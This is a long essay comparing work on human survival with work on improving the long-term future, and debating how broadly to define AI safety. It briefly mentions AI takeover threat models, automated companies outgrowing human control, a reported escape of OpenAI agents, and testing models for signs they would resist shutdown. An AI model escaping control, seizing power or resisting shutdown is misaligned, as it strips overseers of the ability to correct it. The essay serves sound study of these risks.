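MacAskill's Better Futures essays, including those on lock-in and s-risks, compare the value of surviving with the value of improving the future that survivors would have. They model the expected value of the future as p × q. Here p is the chance that we survive this century, and q is how good the future would be if we did, on a scale where 0 is as bad as no future and 1 is about the best we could achieve.

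With p = 0.8 and q = 0.1, which are close to MacAskill's views, the expected value is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Raising p by 0.05 gives 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.085, a gain of 0.005. Raising q by 0.05 gives 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12, a gain of 0.04. The gain from raising q is eight times as large because p is eight times as large as q. Eliminating every risk to survival would raise the expected value only to 0.1, the same as raising q from 0.1 to 0.125.

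Forethought prefers another comparison, which reduces each problem by the same fraction. Solving 1% of the survival problem closes 1% of the gap between p and 1, and solving 1% of the quality problem does the same for q. On the numbers above, work on quality is then worth 36 times as much as work on survival. The table shows how both ratios change. A ratio above 1 favours improving quality, and a ratio below 1 favours survival. The first four rows use Forethought's values, and the last two apply the same formulas to the values of people with different views.

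| p | q | Value of raising q compared with p, same increase | Same fraction of each problem solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | 9,801 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 361 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 36 |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Someone as worried as MIRI's leaders might choose the last row, where survival is clearly more important. The row above it would suit someone who thinks a peaceful and happy world is nearly as good as a future can get. MacAskill sets q low because he thinks such a world could still fall far short of the best futures. He also takes seriously the possibility that value levels off as civilisation grows. If it does, q could be much higher and his argument would be weaker.

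He also counts permanent disempowerment by AI as a failure to survive, so his "survival" requires more than the survival of the human species. Suppose his 20% risk consists of a 5% chance of extinction and a 15% chance of a takeover that leaves people alive in a worthless future. If p is just the probability that people stay alive, it rises to 0.95. The total value is still 0.08, so q falls to about 0.084, and increasing q is now worth about eleven times as much as the same increase in p. A goal of preventing only extinction therefore leaves more to gain from other work than a goal that also includes preventing disempowerment.

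But q may be much harder to raise than p. If a programme of work could raise p by 0.05 or q by only 0.005, work on survival would be worth more, with a gain of 0.005 against 0.004. With these starting values, work on quality is worth at least as much as work on survival only if it raises q by at least an eighth of the amount that work on survival would raise p.

MacAskill considers this the strongest objection to his view. A single foundation can pay for alignment research or a stockpile of protective masks, whereas rights for digital minds and rules for dividing up space would need laws, and perhaps treaties. Research that takes ten years to produce results might also finish after superintelligence arrives. But work on preventing AI takeover looked just as hopeless a decade ago, and dozens of organisations now do it.

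Forethought guesses that improving the future is 10 to 100 times harder than reducing the risks to survival, but also 10 to 100 times more neglected, so these factors roughly cancel out. It also thinks the problem of improving the future is about 100 times larger, yet it concludes only that the two are at least in the same ballpark of priority. That caution is sensible, because its ranges allow for anything from survival work being about five times better to work on improving the future being nearly 100,000 times better.

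The two factors may also be connected. Forethought imagines that the world is equally likely to be well run, with q = 0.19 and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with q = 0.01 and a 38% risk. The averages are still q = 0.1 and p = 0.8. But 38 of every 40 catastrophes happen in the badly run world, so the future saved by preventing one is worth only 0.019 on average. A world that comes close to catastrophe may therefore have a poor future even if it survives, unless somebody also improves how it is run.

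### If the future would be worse than nothing

Forethought assumes that q is positive. If q is negative, greater safety makes the expected future worse. With p = 0.8 and q = −0.1, for example, the expected value is −0.08, and raising p by 0.05 lowers it to −0.085. Raising q by 0.05 still adds 0.04 to the expected value.

The average, q, can be negative even if most futures are good. Suppose there is a 90% chance of a future worth 0.2 and a 10% chance of one filled with suffering. If the bad future is worth −1, q is 0.18 − 0.1 = 0.08, but if it is worth −3, q is 0.18 − 0.3 = −0.12. So people who agree about every probability could still disagree about whether long-term survival is good, because they weigh suffering differently.

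None of this would justify killing anyone or letting people die, because the formula leaves out the lives and rights of people alive today. MacAskill doesn't think we should always do whatever maximises good outcomes, and he says our special obligations to people in the present generally favour work on survival. Someone who fears that q is negative can oppose extinction for those reasons and spend their career on preventing the worst futures, for example by trying to stop dictatorships or cruelty to digital minds.

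### Does anything except extinction last?

One reply to MacAskill is that extinction is permanent, while the effects of almost everything else people do fade. Michelle Hutchinson, who wrote the post about changing priorities, has a strong intuition that it is extremely hard to predictably affect the distant future. For example, reformers may improve a law, and a later government may repeal it. In the debate that Tremlett hosted, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen made a similar point about efforts to improve values and institutions, except where some event is going to lock those values and institutions in.

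MacAskill thinks such an event is quite a bit more likely this century than extinction. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely. MacAskill argues that past instability doesn't settle the question, because history could be like a roulette ball, which bounces unpredictably until it drops into a slot and stays there. If technology gives some people permanent power, the values they hold at that time could matter for as long as civilisation lasts.

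MacAskill also questions whether human extinction would leave the universe as empty as people assume. He thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation on Earth, and gives about even odds that aliens would settle our part of the universe if we didn't. If either replacement would be as good as us, saving humanity adds only about a quarter of the long-term value it would add if nothing replaced us, because the chance that neither appears is about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Mogensen doubts that another species would build a civilisation on Earth, since he finds it plausible that evolution would rarely produce anything like human culture.

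AI takeover makes the reply even harder to defend. The machines would probably build their own civilisation, so preventing a takeover would change who controls the future rather than whether civilisation continues. Someone who thinks we can't predict which civilisations will be better therefore has no long-term reason to prevent a takeover, though they would still have a strong short-term reason, since it might kill them.

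Even preventing extinction has a lasting effect only if humanity then becomes much safer, because otherwise another disaster soon undoes it. Many people hope that settling other planets will provide this safety, since the distance between them would make it almost impossible for one disaster to reach everyone. A commenter on Hutchinson's post replied that this distance could also protect our ideas and social structures. If so, the settlement that would make preventing extinction matter in the long run may also make lock-in more likely.

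### When the two aims conflict

People often don't have to choose between preventing extinction and preventing other grave harms. Hutchinson notes that a pause in AI development would give the world more time to prepare for every kind of risk, and that protecting whistleblowers at AI companies would help expose many of the largest ones. A commenter suggested that a dictator might hand more and more control to AI to stay in power, which would make an AI takeover easier. In that case, preventing the dictatorship would also reduce the risk of extinction.

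Yudkowsky and Soares see no fundamental tension between saving people alive now and getting a good future. They argue in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that backing off from superintelligence serves both aims, even if non-human minds count. This is plausible if the alternative is a machine that kills everyone and creates nothing of value. But the argument doesn't cover how a government would enforce a ban on superintelligence, or what it should do about dangers that a ban wouldn't remove.

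The aims could conflict over surveillance. If AI made it easy to design a virus that could kill everyone, a government might propose to monitor every laboratory, computer and private conversation. Forethought notes that widespread surveillance could reduce the risk of such a catastrophe but also help rulers secure their power.

Suppose the plan raises p from 0.8 to 0.9 but makes permanent dictatorship more likely, so that q falls from 0.1 to 0.08. The expected value of the future then drops from 0.08 to 0.072. Someone who cares only about survival should support the plan, but someone using MacAskill's model should oppose it. If q fell only to 0.09, the expected value would rise to 0.081, and both should support it. The argument is then about how much freedom people would lose under the plan, and agreeing to prevent extinction doesn't help answer that. Many people would reasonably look for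 a less intrusive plan, such as inspecting only the laboratories and companies that handle dangerous materials.

### Changing priorities among longtermists

In May 2026, Hutchinson wrote that longtermists had shifted their focus over the previous few years from extinction to risks such as extreme concentration of human power. She saw some good reasons for the change. AI systems understand what people want better than many had expected, which makes alignment look more promising. Progress has been fast but continuous, so ambitious people have had time to see how useful control of superintelligence would be, while governments may not have had time to respond. She also thought American government was in a worse state than people might have expected at this stage.

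Other causes of the change might not be good reasons for it. The upheaval on OpenAI's board made AI companies' pursuit of power more vivid, but not necessarily more dangerous. Hutchinson also suggested that concern about concentrated power appeals to a larger coalition, because many people find that danger more plausible than extinction. Some longtermists might therefore be emphasising it without quite realising why. The wider appeal of this concern is a problem for the claim that preventing extinction is the natural goal to unite around, since people may find it easier to unite against a danger they already believe in.

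Hutchinson remained unsure. She was inclined to give somewhat more priority than before to risks that wouldn't kill everyone, but worried that she was partly deferring to the general mood.

Two small surveys from the Summit on Existential Security, a February 2026 meeting of people who work on existential risk, fit her account. MacAskill asked 16 attendees where they would send a highly capable person who could work on anything. They ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power first and misaligned, power-seeking AI second. AI's effect on collective decision-making tied for third with how to govern a world with AGI, biological risks came fifth, and AI welfare and rights came seventh of nine. MacAskill warned that the sample was tiny and that those who filled in the form were likely unusual.

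In the other survey, 43 of 59 respondents wanted the field to put more resources into preventing people from using AI to seize power. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), the average answer was +0.78 for that problem and −0.14 for takeover by misaligned AI. The same respondents' median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%.

Someone could consider misaligned AI the greater threat and still want to shift some resources towards preventing human takeovers, because that work may receive much less already. MacAskill guesses that AI safety receives 10 to 100 times as much money and labour from these communities as work on concentrated power does. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on misaligned AI as well.

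The two surveys aren't independent evidence either, because both drew on the same invited group. One critic complained that the organisers had chosen people with similar views and then recommended they read essays about human takeovers. The organisers accepted that the guests were a selected group, but doubted that the reading had much effect. Both surveys also predate OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure that its agents had escaped, which may have made misaligned AI seem more urgent.

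## Would a broader goal serve better?

Someone who fears a permanent dictatorship as much as extinction will find preventing extinction too narrow a goal. Researchers could broaden it to preventing every harm from AI, or only those harms that are as bad as extinction. They could also cooperate on particular projects without a common goal.

| What people would unite around | What it covers | How clear it is | Who might refuse |
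|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing human extinction | The death of the whole species | Fairly clear, apart from cases such as uploaded minds | People who would welcome AI successors or think the risk is negligible |
| Preventing every harm from AI | Anything from a biased loan decision to extinction | Clear only where people agree about what is harmful | People who fear that their own priority will get lost |
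| Preventing anything as bad as extinction | Extinction, and perhaps permanent dictatorship or vast suffering | Depends on how people rank different disasters | People who dispute the ranking |
| Shared projects | Whatever is on the list | Clear for each project | Few people, because joining commits them to little |

### Preventing every harm

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini defend the widest goal in *What Is AI Safety?*. Under their Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. This would include projects on racist loan decisions as well as projects on machines that might overthrow humanity.

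Two other conceptions of AI safety are narrower. Under the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety is mainly or only about catastrophes that future systems might cause. Under the Engineering Conception, it is a branch of safety engineering, and only research that uses engineering methods counts as AI safety research.

Even the Safety Conception leaves out a lot of AI ethics, because many moral questions about AI aren't about reducing harm. One is what gives a company the right to set rules for a billion people, even if the rules are good. Another is what we owe a person whom an algorithm has already treated unjustly. The Safety Conception would also leave out research on using AI to give citizens a bigger say in politics, because that research aims at a benefit.

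Harding and Kirk-Giannini want a concept of AI safety to explain what unites the research that people already recognise as AI safety, and to help reduce the harm that AI causes.

They make a good case that the Catastrophic Conception doesn't explain what unites the field. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and the methods are much the same however bad the harm is. A language model can give bomb-making instructions and produce hate speech because it learned from text containing both. It would be odd to call research on the bomb instructions "safety" and research on the hate speech something else.

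But a field can have one purpose and still contain specialties. Medicine aims at health, and cardiologists still have their own conferences. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say their arguments count against any separate discipline devoted only to existential risk from advanced AI, whatever its name. Shared methods don't support that conclusion, since heart surgeons and brain surgeons share many methods and still have separate specialties.

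Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities to test which concept would reduce harm the most. The first ranks projects by how much they can be expected to reduce harm from AI, and governments consult its experts according to how much they know about reducing that harm. The second considers only catastrophic harm from future systems. The third considers every kind of harm but accepts only engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the first community would reduce harm the most, because the other two automatically neglect some useful projects and experts.

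If success means reducing total harm, a community that chooses projects for that purpose should do better than one that chooses them for any other, unless it makes worse mistakes. That is nearly true by definition, and the same argument works for other measures of success. If success means lowering the chance of extinction, the best community is the one that ranks projects by how much they lower it, and research on biased lending is mostly a distraction. So comparing communities by how much total harm they reduce can't settle the dispute between people who want to reduce every harm and people who think one harm matters far more than the rest.

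Some of their other arguments could persuade even someone who cares only about extinction. They think researchers with wider expertise would have new ideas about catastrophes, because many catastrophes would be larger versions of familiar harms. A permanent loss of political power, for example, might begin with the damage to democracy that social scientists already study. They also worry about gatekeeping that rewards people for already believing in the catastrophe. If two teams ran the same experiment on a present-day model, only the team that claimed it would help with future systems would count as doing "safety" research.

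These arguments are plausible, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't measure how large the effects are. Critch, whose priority is preventing extinction, offers some support in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. He scored ten areas of research by how much they help to prevent existential risks, giving fairness 6 out of 10 and accountability 8. Reliability in unfamiliar conditions, a staple of safety research, got only 1. He calls the scores entirely subjective. Critch reasons that governments are more likely to demand something from companies if researchers have already shown that it is possible. He argues that fairness research shows companies can meet one such demand, which makes it easier to demand other things later, including protection against extinction.

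### Would funders choose on merit?

One worry about such a broad goal is that work on catastrophes would get less support. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that this work would lose only its automatic priority. If it reduces harm more than other work does, a community that chooses on merit will still fund it. If it doesn't, as they suspect, then giving it priority was making people less safe.

This reply works for the imaginary community because that community is stipulated to choose on merit, but a real funder has to guess which project has more merit. Suppose a foundation can afford one of two projects. One would prevent 100 deaths from faulty medical software, and a trial could confirm this. The other might lower the chance of human extinction by one in ten million, which would save 800 lives on average. But nobody can check that figure, and another expert might put the reduction at one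 in a billion, which would save only 8. A foundation that wants to see results will probably fund the medical project, even if the other is better.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that technical work is much easier to do and to assess on systems that already exist. They use this as an argument against the Catastrophic Conception, but it also suggests that reviewers would see the merit of work on present harms more easily, and so might favor it too much. A funder who is sure that extinction outweighs everything else can make the opposite mistake, justifying almost any project by multiplying an invented probability by eight billion lives.

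Reviewers struggle to agree on merit even in well-established sciences. In a study by Elizabeth Pier and colleagues, published in 2018, 43 reviewers assessed 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health and showed essentially no agreement about which were better. All 25 had eventually won funding, so the differences in quality may have been small. But the reviewers were comparing medical projects with each other, which is probably easier than comparing a study of biased hiring with a study of machines that don't exist yet.

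A funder could reserve a fixed share of its budget for work on catastrophic risks and choose projects on merit within that share. This would protect funding for that work, but projects would no longer all compete on the same terms.

### What Britain's institute dropped

Britain set up a public body with something like the broad goal, then narrowed that goal. When the government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it promised that the institute would explore all the risks, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the unlikely but extreme possibility of humanity losing control of AI completely. In February 2025, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. They said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

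Some serious harms have nothing to do with security. The Dutch tax authority, relying partly on a risk-scoring algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud and drove many of them into debt. No attacker was involved, so an institute devoted to security would have little reason to examine such a system.

The British government didn't narrow the institute's work to extinction, though. That work includes fraud, which ruins lives but can't cause human extinction. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, had said that the institute's work wouldn't change, and it kept studying loss of control. In July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research.

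The new name came three days after US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. It is hard to tell how much politics influenced the change, but the announcement included no estimate of how much harm bias and fraud each cause. If other governments choose the same way, a broad definition of AI safety won't protect work on bias or ensure that officials put the worst dangers first.

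### Wider methods and disputed harms

Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, want to widen AI safety in another way. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, they argue that the usual technical agenda can't answer critical questions, and that only a "sociotechnical" approach can limit the dangers of advanced AI. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that this approach treats AI as one part of a larger social system. An engineer might test whether a chatbot refuses to help someone build a bomb, while a sociotechnical researcher might also ask why the company released the chatbot after two days of testing and who has the power to make the company withdraw it.

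This is mainly a proposal about methods, so people who care only about extinction could accept it, and may even need it. Critch and Krueger describe automated companies that outgrow human control. The danger in that scenario comes from competition between companies, so nobody could find it by inspecting one machine.

AI safety research could use a wider range of methods and still leave open who chooses its priorities. The Stanford Center for Ethics in Society, reporting on a workshop that Lazar helped organise, points out that much AI safety work leaves out community advocacy groups, which may have significant knowledge to offer.

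Attempts to widen the label have also annoyed people with very different politics. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Mike Solana of the investment firm Founders Fund complains of a "purposeful confusion of terms". He sees an obvious difference between protecting civilization and worrying about whether an image generator shows enough Muslim women in headscarves when asked for a car mechanic. *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023) criticises a speech in which Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, called for action on "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and communities. Many people applauded, but Chen noted that the speech still tied policy to the idea of safety. People who want justice, or a say in how companies use AI, may not want officials to treat their complaint as a safety problem.

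People can all support "preventing harm" and still disagree about what is harmful. Nearly everyone agrees that car crashes are, but people disagree about whether it is harmful for a machine to take over a dull job, or for an image generator to reproduce the world's existing inequalities. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that safety research mostly assumes that a given outcome is harmful and that researchers can measure it. A coalition with a goal this broad would have to argue about many outcomes for which that assumption doesn't hold.

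### Preventing anything as bad as extinction

A middle course is to aim to prevent extinction and anything comparably bad. Critch adopted this as his definition of AI existential safety after ARCHES. He thinks it fits Bostrom's use of "existential risk", which covers a drastic loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction.

Besides permanent dictatorship, the philosopher Hilary Greaves gives the examples of a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a small population permanently living at subsistence level, and climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support. Greaves thinks these could be about as bad as extinction, even though none of them has to kill everyone.

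The broader goal could attract some people who reject the narrow one. Greaves points out that people who see no great loss in extinction, perhaps because they care most about suffering or about other animals, would probably still see a world dictatorship as a catastrophe.

Extinction is a poor benchmark for people who think a painless end to humanity would be no loss. On their view, a stubbed toe is worse than extinction, so preventing stubbed toes would count as existential safety. Greaves recognises that the benchmark fails in such cases and assumes, for simplicity, that extinction would be enormously bad, but a coalition can't make that assumption on behalf of its members.

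People who all think extinction would be terrible can also disagree about how bad other disasters are by comparison. Imagine a war that kills 6.4 billion of the eight billion people alive today, after which the survivors rebuild. If only people alive today count, the war is 80% as bad as extinction. But suppose future people count too, and 800 billion of them will live unless humanity goes extinct, whether or not the war happens. Extinction would then end or prevent 808 billion lives, so the war would be less than 1% as bad. Someone who counts only people alive today would see preventing the war as existential safety, while someone who also counts future people would see it as a much smaller concern.

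Greaves tries to make the wider category more precise. She prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. Expected value is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their likelihood. She measures this fraction against what would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly, and says that "large" could reasonably mean 90% or 50%.

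This definition works well in a case where some others fail. Suppose a dictatorship takes over the world and there is only a 1% chance that anyone will ever overthrow it. If humanity's "potential" meant the best future still open to it, the takeover wouldn't have reduced that potential at all, because the best future could still happen. But it would greatly reduce the expected value of the future. If a free future is worth 100 and life under the dictatorship is worth 5, the expected value falls from 100 to (0.01 × 100) + (0.99 × 5) = 5.95. That loss of about 94% counts as an existential catastrophe on either threshold.

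But the result depends on putting the value at 5. Someone else might think that people under a dictatorship could still fall in love, raise children and enjoy most of what makes life good, and put the value at 60. The expected value then falls only to 60.4, a loss of about 40%, and the takeover isn't an existential catastrophe by either threshold. Both people would oppose the dictatorship. But if they ran a fund only for existential catastrophes, they would have to agree on whether the dictatorship counted as one before they could spend anything to prevent it. Critch had avoided such arguments in ARCHES by sticking to extinction.

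The wider category does not cover every case of human extinction. Greaves thinks we shouldn't fixate on the human species. If AI systems with our intelligence and capacity for feeling replaced us, she writes, this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Even machines that felt nothing might be acceptable replacements if they created large numbers of beings with very good lives. A coalition with the wider goal would therefore still need to mention human survival separately.

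A coalition could broaden its goal by listing the disasters it wants to prevent, such as human extinction, a world dictatorship that nobody can overthrow, and a permanent takeover by AI. People could support each item without agreeing on how bad it is relative to the others, which would make the list an incompletely theorized agreement. Toby Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested to Greaves that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages. She doubts that it would help much, because people who agreed on which events counted could still disagree about how bad those events were. But a coalition can tolerate that disagreement much more easily than one about what it is trying to prevent.

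Someone has to decide what goes on a list, and each addition could lead some members to leave the coalition. Adding the mass suffering of AI systems, for instance, might drive away people who think machines can't suffer.

### Sharing projects instead of a goal

In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to set priorities for AI safety research, which led to *The Singapore Consensus* (2025). A committee of eight, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Tsinghua University professor Xue Lan, drafted it and revised it after several rounds of comments. Contributors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and several government institutes, though they spoke only for themselves. They included Malo Bourgon of MIRI, which wants to halt dangerous AI development, and Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, who is best known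 for work on bias and accountability.

They agreed on a long list of technical problems in three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling those systems after release. One project would let outside auditors test a model without being able to copy it, and without the developer knowing exactly which tests they ran. Auditors could check whether the model is racially biased, gives help with biological weapons or shows signs that it would resist being shut down, so people with quite different fears have a reason to fund the project. The contributors also looked for research that competitors would gain from sharing, much as Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* also looks for topics on which people with conflicting priorities overlap.

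*The Singapore Consensus* says little about extinction. It acknowledges that experts disagree about the risk of losing control of AI, with some finding it implausible in the next several years and others finding it likely. It cites the 2023 extinction statement as an example of serious concern and concludes that researchers need better ways to assess the risk. Sceptics and pessimists can both support that conclusion, since each group may expect the evidence to prove it right.

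The organisers held a second meeting in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. The revised priorities add a fourth area, society's ability to withstand and recover from failures, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention wasn't enough. The risks they cover range from sexual deepfakes and suicides involving chatbots to cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The discussion of loss of control no longer cites the extinction statement, but it covers gradual disempowerment.

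A list like this is fairly easy to agree on because nobody has to give anything up when a topic is added. In 2026, the contributors admitted that they didn't all agree on how to rank the topics. A funder who can afford five projects out of fifty would still have to choose between present harms and catastrophic ones, with little help from the list.

People with different goals can even disagree about whether a project is useful. The participants in 2026 supported research on helping AI agents cooperate safely. Six years earlier, Critch had rated research on training several agents together only 2 out of 10. He thought it would mostly help companies deploy fleets of fast-moving machines, and he feared that machines very good at cooperating might exclude humans. He still thought cooperation was the most promising part of that area, so the disagreement is partly one of degree. But someone who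 puts extinction first can't assume that every item on a shared list makes extinction less likely.

Both meetings also left out research on AI policy, which the participants would probably have found harder to agree on. This is a serious gap. By 2026 they were warning that technical solutions alone would be far from enough, and that existing methods could have prevented some recent incidents. If companies aren't using the methods they already have, a longer list of research projects won't fix that.

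### A separate name for a narrow field

Researchers could cooperate on all these projects and still keep a smaller field for preventing extinction. Critch wants that field to have its own name, although he grants that uniting people under "AI safety" may seem useful for building a coalition.

In the Future of Life Institute interview, he says he isn't sure it was a mistake at first to use "AI safety" as a euphemism for preventing extinction, because computer scientists had barely begun to discuss bad outcomes of any kind. By 2020, though, he thought the euphemism was causing real problems.

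A separate name would also reflect a difference in the work. According to Critch, "safety" usually refers to sudden events at a particular place, such as a crash, but humanity could destroy itself over many years through the combined actions of many companies and governments. Preventing that is partly a safety problem, but it also resembles ethics, which he describes as principles that stop a lot of agents from messing things up for each other.

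Preventing extinction also requires a much higher standard of reliability. Critch imagines people using an AI system a million times. To be even 55% sure that none of these uses leads to extinction, they need each one to be safe with a probability of about 99.99994%, because 0.9999994 raised to the millionth power is about 0.55. A self-driving car that crashed once in a million trips would be impressively safe, but if each use of an AI system carried the same chance of extinction, humanity would have only about a 37% chance of surviving a million uses.

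Vague terms can mislead specialists as well as the public. In *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, the blogger jbkjr admits having assumed that solving alignment would prevent an existential catastrophe. Critch's distinction between the two made it obvious that this assumption needed its own argument.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini would still object that a separate field encourages gatekeeping. Researchers might add a paragraph about extinction to every grant application, and people who doubted the danger might stay away. The Future of Life Institute tries to leave room for doubters, since its definition of existential safety research includes arguments that existing lists of technical problems are misguided. The danger of gatekeeping is also much greater if one group controls all the money and advice for AI safety than if it runs one specialty among several.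 In Harding and Kirk-Giannini's thought experiment, the catastrophic community makes up the whole of AI safety, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a small existential field worked alongside a larger one.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which grades the leading AI companies, shows how this can work. It grades current harms and existential safety separately, along with other subjects such as governance. In the July 2025 edition, the best overall grade was a C+, but no company did better than a D on existential safety, which the overall grades alone would not have shown.
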